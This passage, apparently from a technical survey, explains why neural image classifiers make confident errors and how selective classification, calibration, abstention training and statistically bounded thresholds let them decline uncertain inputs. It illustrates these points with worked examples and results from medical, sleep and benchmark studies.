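3. From there on, the logits are $z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha v_k + a_k$, with fixed numbers $v_k$ and $a_k$.
4. Unless two classes tie for the largest $v_k$, the leading logit pulls away from the others in proportion to α, and the softmax confidence approaches 1.

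For example, let the three logits be 2α + 1, 1.5α + 3 and −α. At α = 1 the second class leads with a confidence of 0.81. At α = 4 the first two classes are tied. Above α = 4 the first class leads, with a confidence of 0.95 at α = 10 and 0.9997 at α = 20, although only the image's contrast has increased.

The theorem means that ordinary training cannot make a ReLU network with a softmax output uncertain everywhere outside its data. It applies less in practice because pixels have a maximum brightness, so a camera never produces an image at α = 20. The rotated 8 also contained much the same pixel values as an upright one, but in different places.

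### Real evidence for the wrong class

Some confident errors come from shortcuts, which are patterns that reliably predict the label in the training data but are not part of what defines the class. Suppose that a training set contains equal numbers of huskies and Labradors, and that snow appears in 95% of the husky photographs and 5% of the Labrador photographs. If a dog's shape doesn't indicate which breed it is, snow in the picture correctly raises the probability of a husky from 0.5 to 0.95. The network is well calibrated on test images from the same source. At a ski resort, where every dog stands in snow, the network uses the same rule and labels an unclear Labrador "husky" with a confidence of 0.95.

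The images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved suggest that a network may need little evidence to assign a class. Images the network labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those it labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Such strokes help tell real digits apart, but the network never had to learn that a digit also needs its other parts, because its training images contained only digits. A rotated 8 could resemble a 6 for a similar reason, if the rotation moves strokes to where only a 6 usually has them.

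Checking calibration on ordinary test data cannot reveal a shortcut that also works on that data. Rabanser and Papernot tested networks under changed conditions, using CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur, simulated weather and digital distortion at five levels of severity, and a cancer-detection dataset whose test scans came from a different hospital. As the shift grew, accuracy at each coverage (the share of inputs the network answers) fell further below what it would be if every correct prediction ranked above every wrong one. The networks made more errors, and softmax confidence also became worse at identifying them.

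### Changes that leave the confidence unchanged

The penultimate features can contain signs of an error that the confidence does not register. A small change in the features alters softmax confidence in proportion to its component along the gradient

$$\nabla_h\, p_{(1)} = p_{(1)} \sum_k p_k\,(w_{(1)} - w_k),$$

where $w_{(1)}$ is the weight vector of the predicted class. This is a single direction. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that confidence is insensitive, to first order, to changes in every direction at right angles to it. In ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer with 768 penultimate features, that leaves 767 of 768 dimensions.

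Suppose a classifier uses pointed ears, fur and slit pupils to tell huskies from Labradors, with weights of (3, 1, 2) for husky and (1, 1, 2) for Labrador. Only the ears affect the confidence, because fur and slit pupils raise both logits equally. A cat with slit pupils therefore gets the same confidence as a husky with the same ears and no slit pupils.

The argument has limits, some of which Shin and Kim state. It holds only locally, because the gradient points in a different direction for each image and a large change at right angles to it can still alter the confidence. It also does not show that the ignored directions contain anything useful. Any smooth score that returns one number ignores some directions in this way, even a perfect estimate of the probability of being right. To add to softmax confidence, a second score must therefore vary when the confidence does not, but such variation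 does not guarantee that the score adds anything. Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, measures this variation.

A stronger version of this argument holds for changes of any size in networks with few classes. If a linear layer turns 512 features into ten logits, the features can change along at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. No score computed from the logits alone, including the largest logit and the energy, can detect these changes. ViT-B/16 has more ImageNet classes than features, so its logits may preserve all the information in the features, but reducing them to one confidence value still discards most of it.

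### Why recalibration helps little

Calibration methods adjust the confidence after training so that it matches the observed accuracy. If predictions with a confidence of 0.99 are right 90% of the time, the adjusted score is 0.90. This makes a threshold easier to interpret, and Chow's rule requires calibrated confidence. But a strictly increasing adjustment keeps the predictions in the same order, so at each coverage the classifier answers the same images and makes the same errors. In this example, a threshold of 0.90 on the adjusted score accepts the same predictions as a threshold of 0.99 on the original score.

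An adjustment that is flat in places can make failure detection worse. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the scores in an interval with one value, so the scores no longer distinguish the predictions in that interval. Rabanser and Papernot cite Le-Coz and colleagues, who found that both binning and methods that rescale each class's logit separately consistently lowered AUROC for failure detection.

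The two Fashion-MNIST networks show that a better calibrated network can be worse at ranking its predictions by uncertainty. Ruijs and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to compare the average entropy of right and wrong predictions in each class. The separation was clearer in the VGG network, although it was the worse calibrated of the two. They suspect that the sharp separation is a sign of overfitting. Whatever its cause, the separation is useful for abstention if it persists on new images, but a difference between averages is weak evidence about the most confident errors.

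The most common calibration method is temperature scaling, with the temperature *T* as the constant that divides the logits. If the predicted class leads class *j* by a gap $d_j$, the confidence becomes

$$p_{(1)}^{(T)} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}.$$

With two classes there is only one gap, so no choice of *T* can change the order of the images. With more classes it can:

| Logits | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 5 |
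|---|---|---|
| (3, 2.9, −10) | 0.525 | 0.487 |
| (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.576 | 0.379 |

At *T* = 1 the second image ranks higher because its top class has a clearer lead. At *T* = 5 the first ranks higher because one of its three classes has a logit far below the top one. As *T* approaches zero, only the nearest rival matters and the images are ranked by logit margin. As *T* grows very large, all rivals count equally and the images are ranked by the top logit minus the average logit.

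Rabanser and Papernot understate how much temperature scaling reorders inputs. They argue that it affects only a vanishingly small subset, because the confidences of two images cross only at isolated temperatures. But two images change places whenever their crossing point lies between the old temperature and the new one, and in the table small changes to the logits would not prevent the swap. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved the ranking in most of their ImageNet networks, while Rabanser and Papernot found almost no change on CIFAR-100. The direction of the adjustment also matters. Correcting an overconfident network requires a temperature above 1, but the underconfident networks in Cattelan and Silva's study gained from a temperature below 1.

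### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot measure how much accuracy is lost through imperfect ranking and other causes. If the accuracy at full coverage is *a*, a perfect ranking has an accuracy of 1 up to a coverage *c* of *a*, and *a*/*c* beyond that. The selective classification gap Δ(*c*) is this value minus the classifier's actual accuracy at the same coverage. They propose the bound

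$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

| Term | Source of the gap | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | The image does not determine the label | Repeated labelling, losses that tolerate wrong labels |
| Approximation | The model is too weak to learn the best rule | A larger network, or distillation from one |
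| Ranking | The score puts likely errors above likely correct answers | Ensembles, or a predictor of errors that uses the features |
| Statistical | The test set is finite | More validation data |
| Miscellaneous | Training did not converge, or conditions changed | Better optimisation, adaptation to the new data |

The list is a useful guide to diagnosis, but the formula does not hold as printed. Suppose class 1 has a true probability of 0.4 for every image and the classifier always predicts it. At a coverage of 0.4, a perfect ranking would have an accuracy of 1 and the classifier has 0.4, so the gap is 0.6. Under the paper's definitions, the Bayes term is 0.4 and the approximation and ranking terms are both zero, so the terms add up to less than the gap. Comparing the classifier's chance of being right with that of the best possible rule repairs the approximation term, which becomes 0.2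 and brings the total to 0.6. But then the Bayes and approximation terms always add up to the classifier's selective risk, so the bound holds even without the ranking term, and the terms should not be read as shares of the gap.

The experiments do not depend on the formula. Rabanser and Papernot varied the ambiguity by using versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with labels from several people and selecting the images on which those people disagreed most. Accuracy on these images was lower at every coverage. They varied model strength by comparing a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and StanfordCars, and found smaller gaps for the stronger networks.

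They then compared four ways of computing confidence on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of every network but left the gap almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which gradually replaces doubtful training labels with the network's own predictions, narrowed the gap slightly. An ensemble of five networks narrowed it the most.

The researchers also tested whether the classifier's features contain information about errors that is not reflected in its confidence. They trained a small second network to predict, from a ResNet-18's 512 penultimate features, whether the classifier was wrong. On CIFAR-10, this predictor was little better than the classifier's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, it was substantially better, with or without temperature scaling, but it had almost no advantage over the ensemble or self-adaptive training. On StanfordCars, the ensemble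 was the only method it did not improve on by much.

This supports Shin and Kim's premise more directly than their geometric argument does, because it shows that the discarded directions contained useful information on the harder datasets. However, the comparison used squared error, which also improves when a predictor only corrects the scale of the confidence. The advantage remained after temperature scaling, so scale is unlikely to explain all of it.

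### Label smoothing

Label smoothing stops the loss from falling indefinitely as the logits grow. With smoothing ε and *K* classes, the target is 1 − ε + ε/*K* for the correct class and ε/*K* for every other class. For ten classes and ε = 0.1, these targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, and a larger gap increases it.

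Label smoothing can reduce overconfidence and still make confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification and How to Fix It* (2024), Xia, Laurent and colleagues found that it consistently worsened this ranking across several large tasks and architectures. They attribute the effect to how smoothing changes the gradients. Compared with plain labels, it adds a downward push of ε − ε/*K* on the top logit when the prediction is correct and an upward push of ε/*K* when it is wrong. With ε = 0.1 and *K* = 10 classes, these are 0.09 and 0.01. Training therefore holds back the top logit most where the network is likely to be right, which makes correct and wrong predictions harder to tell apart.

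In theory, label smoothing could preserve the ranking of predictions by confidence. A network that reached the exact minimum of the smoothed loss would output (1 − ε)*P* + ε/*K* for a class with true probability *P*, which increases with *P*. The damage must therefore come from how real networks approach that minimum on limited data. Xia and colleagues found that normalising the logits after training recovered the lost performance. Cattelan and Silva corrected underconfidence in the same way, and this result fits their suspicion that softened labels caused it.

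### Training a network to abstain

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained networks with an extra output for abstention, which required a new loss. Let $p_a$ be the probability of abstaining, and $q_y$ the probability of the labelled class after dividing the class probabilities by $1 - p_a$ so that they sum to one. The loss for a training image is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-p_a)\,(-\ln q_y) + \alpha \ln \frac{1}{1-p_a}.$$

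Abstaining reduces the first term, the usual cross-entropy, and increases the second, a penalty weighted by α. If $q_y$ stays fixed and the cross-entropy exceeds α, the loss is lowest at $1 - p_a = \alpha/(-\ln q_y)$. Otherwise, the loss is lowest without abstaining.

With α = 1, an image whose labelled class has $q_y$ = 0.1 has a cross-entropy of 2.30, which is also its loss without abstention. The loss is 1.83 at the best value of $p_a$ (0.57) and 2.53 at $p_a$ = 0.9. For an image with $q_y$ = 0.9, the cross-entropy is 0.11, and any abstention increases the loss. A very large α gives an ordinary classifier, and a value near zero allows the network to abstain on everything. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained without abstention for 20 passes through the data, then started with a small α and raised it steadily, so that the network abstained on fewer images as it learned.

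In one experiment, 10% of the STL-10 training images were smudged and given random labels. The network learned to abstain on smudged test images and almost nothing else. On the images it did answer, however, its risk-coverage curve closely followed that of an ordinary network with a softmax threshold. Results clearly improved when the training images on which the network had abstained were removed and an ordinary classifier was trained on the rest. Late in training, after the learning rate was reduced, the abstaining network began to memorise the random labels instead of abstaining.

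A classifier can learn to use an abstention class only for difficulties that occur in its training set. The training set included thousands of examples in which smudges made labels unreliable, but a dog-breed classifier trained only on dogs has no such examples for cats.

*Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 1.04 million cancer pathology reports. The convolutional network's filters slide over words instead of pixels, and it makes five separate predictions about each report. American cancer registries require an accuracy of at least 97%, so the researchers tuned the abstention to reach it.

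| Prediction | Classes | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site of the cancer | 70 | 91.8% | 97.6% | 17.5% |
| Subsite | 325 | 68.7% | 97.5% | 72.0% |
| Histology (tissue type) | 599 | 78.6% | 97.5% | 78.5% |
| Side of the body | 7 | 91.7% | 97.6% | 21.5% |
| Behaviour | 4 | 98.0% | 97.9% | 0.3% |
| All five together | – | 52.2% | 97.5% | 87.3% |

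For histology, the ordinary network could have answered 81% of the reports at this accuracy if its predictions had been perfectly ranked (0.786/0.9745). The abstaining network answered 21%. If both networks would have been right about equally often when answering every report, the abstaining network withheld nearly three quarters of its correct answers to avoid the errors.

Although 97% of the system's answers were correct overall, its performance also varied widely between classes. It never output "mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma", a rare class of breast cancer with 9,258 reports. It abstained on 94% of those reports and mislabeled the other 6%, so none of its answers on them were correct.

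To find out why the errors occurred, Dhaubhadel and colleagues computed an attribution for each word by multiplying its input values by the gradient of the class score. They added up the attributions of repeated words and looked for the main patterns across about 13,000 reports for each of two cancers, lung and breast. They identified four sources of error:

- **Related classes.** Squamous cell carcinoma is a type of non-small cell carcinoma, but training treated the two as unrelated alternatives. One report contained both terms.
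- **Wrong or unsupported labels.** One report described ductal carcinoma, and the network predicted that. The official label was the mixed type, perhaps because the registrar had seen other documents.
- **Missing information.** The report did not contain what was needed to determine the class.
- **Conflicting evidence.** Different words in the same report supported different classes.

Few of these errors are caused by the network alone. In the second case, the prediction may have been the best reading of the text, so no confidence score computed from the report could reliably flag it as wrong. Dhaubhadel and colleagues suggest excluding some reports from training, having experts review the conflicting ones, and reducing the penalty for confusing a class with its subtype.

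### What is specific to convolution

Most of these causes have little to do with convolution. Any classifier with a softmax output distributes all its probability among known classes, and cross-entropy training pushes any network to widen the differences between its logits. Shortcuts come from the training data, and the argument about orthogonal directions applies to vision transformers too. Rabanser and Papernot found similar limits in Gemma 3, a family of language models. On multiple-choice questions, temperature scaling again improved calibration without narrowing the gap. The excess area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.018 for the easiest quarter of one question set and 0.316 for the quarter with the least reliable answers.

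Hein and colleagues' theorem covers every network built from ReLU and linear operations, with or without convolution. It does not directly apply to networks that normalise their features just before the final layer, as many vision transformers and some newer convolutional networks do. Normalisation fixes the spread of the feature vector, so the logits stay bounded however much an image is brightened, but they can still be large enough to give a confidence of 99.99%.

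Convolution contributes to some errors. The same filter runs over the whole image, so a network recognises a shifted shape more easily than a rotated one. Averaging over positions also loses the arrangement of the parts, so an image with familiar parts in the wrong places can produce strong evidence for a class.

Not all convolutional networks are overconfident. The ordinary network that Manchingal trained on ImageNet had an accuracy of 78.6% and an ECE of 40%. Overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 21.4%, because confidence cannot exceed 100%, so the network must have been underconfident on many images. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared many image classifiers and found that the newest, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Their calibration also suffered less under distribution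 shift than that of earlier networks. Model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the advantage, which suggests that architecture plays a part. Training also matters. Shin and Kim tested two versions of the ViT-B/16 architecture with different fine-tuning, and softmax confidence ranked the errors of one better than those of the other.

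## Setting the threshold

A confidence score only ranks inputs, so someone still has to choose the threshold below which the classifier should decline to answer. The usual way is to run the classifier on held-out data (labelled inputs not used in training) and pick a threshold that meets a requirement on cost, coverage or risk.

The ten ranked predictions from the first section, with errors at ranks 4 and 9, can serve as a small held-out set. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.3 for an abstention. Answering the top eight gives a total penalty of 1.6 (one error and two abstentions), the lowest for any cut-off. If the penalty for an abstention is only 0.1, answering the top three gives the lowest total. Chow's rule gives the threshold without this search, but only if the probabilities are correct.

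A clinic that can review a fifth of its scans would instead fix the coverage at 0.8 and place the threshold between ranks 8 and 9. This needs no labels, because coverage depends only on the scores.

With a permitted risk of 15%, the highest coverage that qualifies is again 0.8, where one answer in eight is wrong. With a limit of 10%, only the top three answers remain, all of them right. But three right answers are weak evidence of a low error rate, because a classifier that is wrong 37% of the time would still get three in a row right one time in four.

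### Why 0.7 has no common meaning

Rescaling a two-class network's logits changes its confidences but not their order, so the same threshold accepts different images. Halving the logits lowers a confidence of 0.82 to 0.68, and a threshold of 0.7 then rejects that image. The threshold would have to drop to 0.60 to accept the same images as before.

Typical confidence also varies between trained networks. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 whose confidence averaged 0.981 on 1,000 held-out images, although its accuracy was only 92.4%. With an average that high, a threshold of 0.7 would reject at most about 6% of the images. In an underconfident network with 1,000 classes, like many of those Cattelan and Silva examined, the same threshold could reject a large share of correct predictions.

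The same network can need different thresholds on different data. In *Multi-Pathology Chest X-Ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) used a convolutional network that gives a separate probability for each of four findings. They withheld a prediction when the entropy over "present" and "absent" was too high. For oedema (fluid in the lungs), the same threshold of 0.69 nats withheld 15.0% of predictions on one collection of X-rays, PadChest, and 0.9% on another, MIMIC-CXR.

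### Bounding the risk

Suppose an engineer fixes one threshold in advance and the classifier accepts *m* held-out images, *k* of them wrongly. The true error rate among accepted images may be higher than *k*/*m*. The standard upper bound *U*, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the error rate at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only δ:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i}\, U^i (1-U)^{m-i} = \delta$$

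With no errors, only the first term remains, and the bound becomes

$$U = 1 - \delta^{1/m}.$$

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. If none of 149 accepted examples is wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is just below 2%. With no errors among 100, the bound is about 3%. If one accepted example is wrong, the engineer needs 236 accepted examples to bring the bound below 2%.

This calculation is not valid for the best of several thresholds. If an engineer tries ten thresholds and each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 50%. Picking the threshold with the most favourable result makes it more likely that the chosen threshold's bound is too low.

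Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, built a correction for this into an algorithm called Selection with Guaranteed Risk. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, *m* labelled examples, a target risk and δ. *Trading via Selective Classification* (2021) later used the same algorithm, which works by binary search:

1. Sort the examples by confidence and place the threshold at the middle one.
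2. Count the accepted examples and the errors among them.
3. Compute *U*, using δ divided by the number of steps, which is log₂ *m* rounded up.
4. If *U* is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise raise it. Each move halves the range still to search.
5. After the last step, return the threshold and its bound.

With 1,000 examples there are ten steps, so each bound uses 0.005 instead of 0.05. A bound below 2% then requires 263 accepted examples without an error, compared with 149 for a single threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv solve the equation for *U* numerically because simpler formulas give looser bounds. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, gives 10% for 149 examples without an error.

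Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed a top-5 error rate of 2% on ImageNet with a probability of 99.9%, while their classifier answered almost 60% of test images. In top-5 error, a prediction is right if the true class is among the network's five most probable.

Dividing δ by ten accounts for the ten thresholds the search visits. But the labels influence which threshold the search tries next, so a stricter correction would count every threshold it could have reached. Listing the candidates before looking at the labels avoids this problem.

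The guarantee applies to the error rate over many future inputs, not to any single answer. It also assumes that the held-out examples and the deployment inputs are independent draws from the same population, which the held-out data cannot confirm.

### What a guarantee costs in coverage

Gogulapati's experiment shows how much the guarantee reduces coverage when labels are scarce. He compared five scores on the same network: softmax confidence, entropy, the distance from an image's features to the centre of the predicted class, and two combinations of these. Both combinations used logistic regression, which learns a weight for each input. The first combined confidence with entropy, and the second combined all three signals.

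He used separate images to train the network, compute the class centres, fit the combinations and set the thresholds. The guarantee requires this separation. Any weight for combining scores, including the one in Shin and Kim's CANARY, must be fixed before the threshold data are used.

For each score he listed 21 candidate thresholds in advance and tested them with 250, 500 and 1,000 labelled images. That makes 315 combinations across all scores, so he divided δ by 315. With this correction, a bound of 5% requires at least 171 accepted images without an error, compared with 59 for a single threshold. The table gives the results for entropy with a permitted risk of 5%.

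| Labelled images | Accepted | Errors | Upper bound | Test coverage | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 178 | 0 | 4.80% | 70.8% | 0.65% |
| 500 | 401 | 4 | 4.22% | 80.6% | 1.30% |
| 1,000 | 846 | 15 | 4.03% | 84.8% | 2.05% |

With 250 labels, the system rejected 29% of the test images to satisfy a 5% risk limit, though its actual risk was below 1%. Most of this excess rejection comes from accounting for 315 combinations at once. Gogulapati suggests that a shorter list or a sequential test could recover some coverage. One such test starts at the strictest threshold, moves down in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, without dividing δ.

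Weaker scores lose more coverage. The distance score had an AUROC of 0.822 for failure detection, against 0.923 for entropy, and it could not meet the 5% limit with 250 or 500 labels. With 1,000 labels, it reached 62% coverage. The combination of all three signals had an AUROC of 0.881. It could not meet the limit with 250 labels, but it reached 68% coverage with 500 and 81% with 1,000. Confidence, whether used alone or combined with entropy, did about as well as entropy alone.

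All 27 rules that met their limit had a test risk below their upper bound. This is weaker evidence for the bounds than it seems, because the rules share one network and one set of images, and the other permitted risk, 10%, was higher than the network's error rate without abstention (7.1%).

Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* contains no test under distribution shift. Gogulapati used only clean CIFAR-10 images and explicitly makes no claim about shifted data.

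### When deployment data differ

A classifier can meet an error limit on held-out data and still exceed it at a new site. In *A Hybrid Approach for Brain-Tumor Detection and Classification from MRI Images*, Majib, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested 28 versions of a classifier that never abstains. Average accuracy was 99.1% on held-out scans from the public collections used in training, and 89.5% on 682 scans from a hospital in Dhaka. An engineer who applied a 2% error limit to the first figure would have let the system answer every case, and more than 10% of its answers at the hospital would have been wrong.

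Testing on more held-out scans from the same collections would not have revealed this. When the researchers removed the skull and background from the images, average accuracy fell to 98.0% on the public scans but rose to 93.8% on the hospital's. The original networks had probably relied partly on borders or scanner patterns that did not carry over to the hospital's scans.

Coverage can also shift. Aperstein and colleagues aimed by default to withhold no more than 25% of predictions, but the network withheld more in six of their twelve combinations of finding and X-ray collection, up to 46%.

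Their results also show that abstaining more often does not necessarily improve the remaining answers. They report the AUROC on those answers, which measures how well the classifier separates X-rays with a finding from those without it. They do not report accuracy, so the selective risk is unknown.

| Collection and finding | Coverage | AUROC without abstention | AUROC with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
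| PadChest, oedema | 85% | 75.6 | 78.8 |
| NIH, effusion | 54% | 80.9 | 78.6 |
| NIH, consolidation | 57% | 73.3 | 68.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR, effusion | 97% | 90.7 | 91.1 |

On the NIH collection, the network withheld nearly half of its predictions for two findings and separated the remaining cases less well than before. Aperstein and colleagues attribute this to differences between the datasets. That can explain only part of it, because the network's pretraining data included NIH images.

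An operator can at least monitor coverage in deployment because this needs no labels. If a system that answered 85% of held-out images suddenly answers 60%, the inputs have probably changed. Steady coverage is less informative because a shortcut that stops working can produce errors without lowering the classifier's confidence.

### How an average hides a rare class

A risk limit can hold exactly and still permit a high error rate in one class. Suppose a classifier answers 10,000 scans, of which 9,900 are healthy and 100 show a tumour:

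| True class | Answer "healthy" | Answer "tumour" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 9,780 | 120 | 1.2% |
| Tumour | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| All | 9,860 | 140 | 2.0% |

The selective risk is 2%, but the classifier misses four tumours out of five.

In *COVER*, Song, Deng and colleagues (2026) used a network that assigns each 30 seconds of brain activity in sleep recordings to waking or one of four sleep stages. Its accuracy was 76% without abstention. They set a 5% limit on the selective risk, chose the threshold on four people and tested it on another, repeating this until each of 20 people had been tested once.

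With softmax confidence, the system answered 31.5% of the recordings at a risk of 3.9%. The paper's own score, which is trained to predict the network's errors partly from its disagreements with a second model, raised coverage to 50.4% at a risk of 4.5%. These figures weight every person equally.

The system answered 21,455 stretches and got 982 wrong. N1, the lightest stage of sleep, accounted for only 288 of the answered stretches but 269 of the errors, an error rate of 93%. Someone using the system to study falling asleep would get mostly wrong answers about N1, even though the overall error rate is below the limit.

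The 5% limit also had no statistical guarantee. Thousands of stretches from four sleepers are not independent examples, because a person with unusual brain activity may cause errors all night. Song and colleagues calculate that one standard bound, applied to four people, could not rule out a risk of 100% even if the system made no errors. One of the other scores they tested, based only on the disagreement between the two models, exceeded the limit, with a risk of 5.17%.

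### Thresholds and limits for each class

One response is to give each predicted class its own threshold. In *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"*, Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2022) learn a softmax threshold for each class from held-out data. They maximise accuracy on the accepted predictions, provided that the rejected ones are more often wrong than right, with some allowance for chance. The user doesn't have to specify a cost or a permitted risk. Their project page reports that, on ImageNet, this method improves selective accuracy by 0.4% and coverage by 1.3% compared with a single threshold.

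These thresholds depend on the class the network *predicts*, which makes them less useful for catching missed cases. In the tumour table, all 80 missed tumours are among the "healthy" answers, but only 0.8% of those answers are wrong, so an engineer checking that class would see no reason to raise its threshold.

Setting a separate threshold for each class also leaves less held-out data for each threshold. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50 images per class. If the network accepted all 50 and made no errors, the upper bound on that class's error rate would be 5.8%. For the bounds to hold for all 1,000 classes at once, each would have to rise to 18%.

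*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, by Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), limits missed cases by capping the error rate for each *true* class. For two classes, the method trains one rule that marks inputs as possibly healthy and another that marks them as possibly tumours. If only one rule marks an input, the classifier gives that answer. If both do, it abstains, and if neither does, it gives a default answer. Training minimises how often both rules mark the same input. It does so under the constraint that the "tumour" rule misses at most a share α₁ of tumours and the "healthy" rule misses at most a share α₀ of healthy scans.

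The guarantee allows each error rate to exceed its limit by a margin ε that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training examples from that class. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the rare class, where it usually matters most. Randomising removes the margin on average. With probability α/(α + ε) the system uses the trained rule, and otherwise it marks every input as possible for that class. The expected error rate is then at most α, but the system abstains more often.

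Kalan and colleagues tested the method with small networks on tables of measurements, not images, and set limits of 5% for both classes. They compared it with a 2014 method by Lei, which sets thresholds on estimated class probabilities. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Data | Error, class 0 | Error, class 1 | Abstains | Lei's method abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spine patients | 4.7% | 5.4% | 26% | 35% |
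| Telescope events | 4.2% | 4.9% | 43% | 60% |
| Vowel sounds | 5.5% | 4.8% | 45% | 56% |
| Motor faults | 4.4% | 5.4% | 2% | 28% |

The method abstained less than Lei's on all four datasets. On three of them, the average error for one class slightly exceeded its limit, and errors in single runs varied more. For the spine patients, the class 1 error had a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, so a clinic that trained the system once could get an error well above 5%.

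The definition of error also matters here. Kalan and colleagues divide a class's errors by all its cases, including those on which the classifier abstained. By that measure, the sleep system's error rate for N1 is only 9.6% (269 out of 2,804), because it abstained on most N1 stretches. Among the N1 stretches it answered, the rate is 93%. The system would have met a 10% limit on the first measure, so anyone who relies on the answers also needs a limit on each class's error rate among answered cases.

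## Comparing and combining the criteria

Changing the threshold changes how many inputs the classifier answers, but not how the score ranks them. To find out which score ranks inputs best, researchers have to test several scores on the same networks and inputs. No study has compared all the criteria this way, but several have compared some of them, and a few have tested whether combining two scores works better than using either alone.

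### Softmax confidence against its rivals

In 2023, Jaeger and colleagues presented the broadest early comparison. They trained networks on six image datasets and tested about a dozen scores on four kinds of input: ordinary test images, unseen kinds of a known class, corrupted images (noisy or blurred, for example), and new classes. The table gives the AURC for some of these scores on networks trained on CIFAR-100.

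| Network and score | Ordinary | Unseen kinds | Corrupted | New: CIFAR-10 | New: house numbers | New: Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, softmax | 0.070 | 0.230 | 0.289 | 0.312 | 0.533 | 0.321 |
| Convolutional, softmax with dropout | 0.067 | 0.217 | 0.269 | 0.311 | 0.546 | 0.318 |
| Convolutional, largest logit | 0.088 | 0.233 | 0.312 | 0.318 | 0.544 | 0.270 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.014 | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.238 | 0.456 | 0.255 |
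| Transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.021 | 0.158 | 0.083 | 0.219 | 0.470 | 0.222 |

Softmax confidence, with or without Monte Carlo dropout, was best or close to best everywhere except on new classes. There, the Mahalanobis distance beat it on two of the three collections, and the largest logit beat it on one.

None of the alternative methods did well on every dataset. ConfidNet, which estimates the probability of the true class, halved the AURC on ordinary cancer scans (from 0.010 to 0.005) but more than doubled it on photographs from wildlife cameras (from 0.062 to 0.143). Dropout did badly on cancer scans from another hospital, where it raised the transformer's AURC from 0.063 to 0.304.

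The study also cast doubt on splitting uncertainty into ambiguity and disagreement. If disagreement signals novelty, it should have done better than average entropy on new classes, but it did worse for the convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers, with an AURC of 0.453 against 0.429.

Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic puts softmax confidence at a disadvantage. When the top logit exceeds the others by more than about 17, the confidence rounds to exactly 1, so leads of 18 and 25 get the same score. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the AUROC of the transformer's softmax confidence for failure detection from 0.949 to 0.859. Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers or dividing the logits by a temperature first. A comparison that does neither may overstate a new method's advantage over softmax confidence.

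*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) also found that no advanced score consistently beat softmax confidence across a range of medical datasets.

The newest large comparison gives a similar result. Shin and Kim tested 19 existing scores on altered versions of ImageNet. On each of the three networks they report in detail, softmax confidence ranked errors better than any logit, activation or distance score used alone. With ViT-B/16, its average AUROC was 0.854, compared with 0.826 for the Trust Score, 0.802 for the largest logit, 0.774 for the energy and 0.494 (about chance) for the distance to the nearest training examples.

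### Images that people would decline to label

*VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used human behaviour as the standard for classifiers that sorted photographs of ten mammals. Of the 900 test images, 300 were clear enough to require an answer, and 400 required abstention because they showed something else, such as a truck, a donkey, a drawing or a creature assembled from two animals. The other 200 were cropped or degraded, and 134 people labelled each of them or declined to.

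The researchers turned every score into a probability of abstaining and measured how far the model's probabilities were from people's answers. For an image on which everyone agrees, their measure, the Hellinger distance, is

$$\sqrt{1-\sqrt{q}},$$

where *q* is the probability that the model gives to the agreed response. A distance of 0.81 on a truck corresponds to an abstention probability of about 0.12, and a distance of 0.61 to about 0.39. The table compares the entropy of the softmax with the distance to the nearest training examples, for a DenseNet (a convolutional network) trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Lower is better.

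| Images | DenseNet, entropy | DenseNet, nearest examples | Transformer, entropy | Transformer, nearest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.094 | 0.272 | 0.064 | 0.399 |
| Other animals and objects | 0.813 | 0.612 | 0.211 | 0.450 |
| Close relatives, such as donkeys | 0.819 | 0.615 | 0.439 | 0.556 |
| Drawings and sculptures | 0.864 | 0.664 | 0.650 | 0.300 |
| Cropped or degraded | 0.614 | 0.565 | 0.262 | 0.452 |

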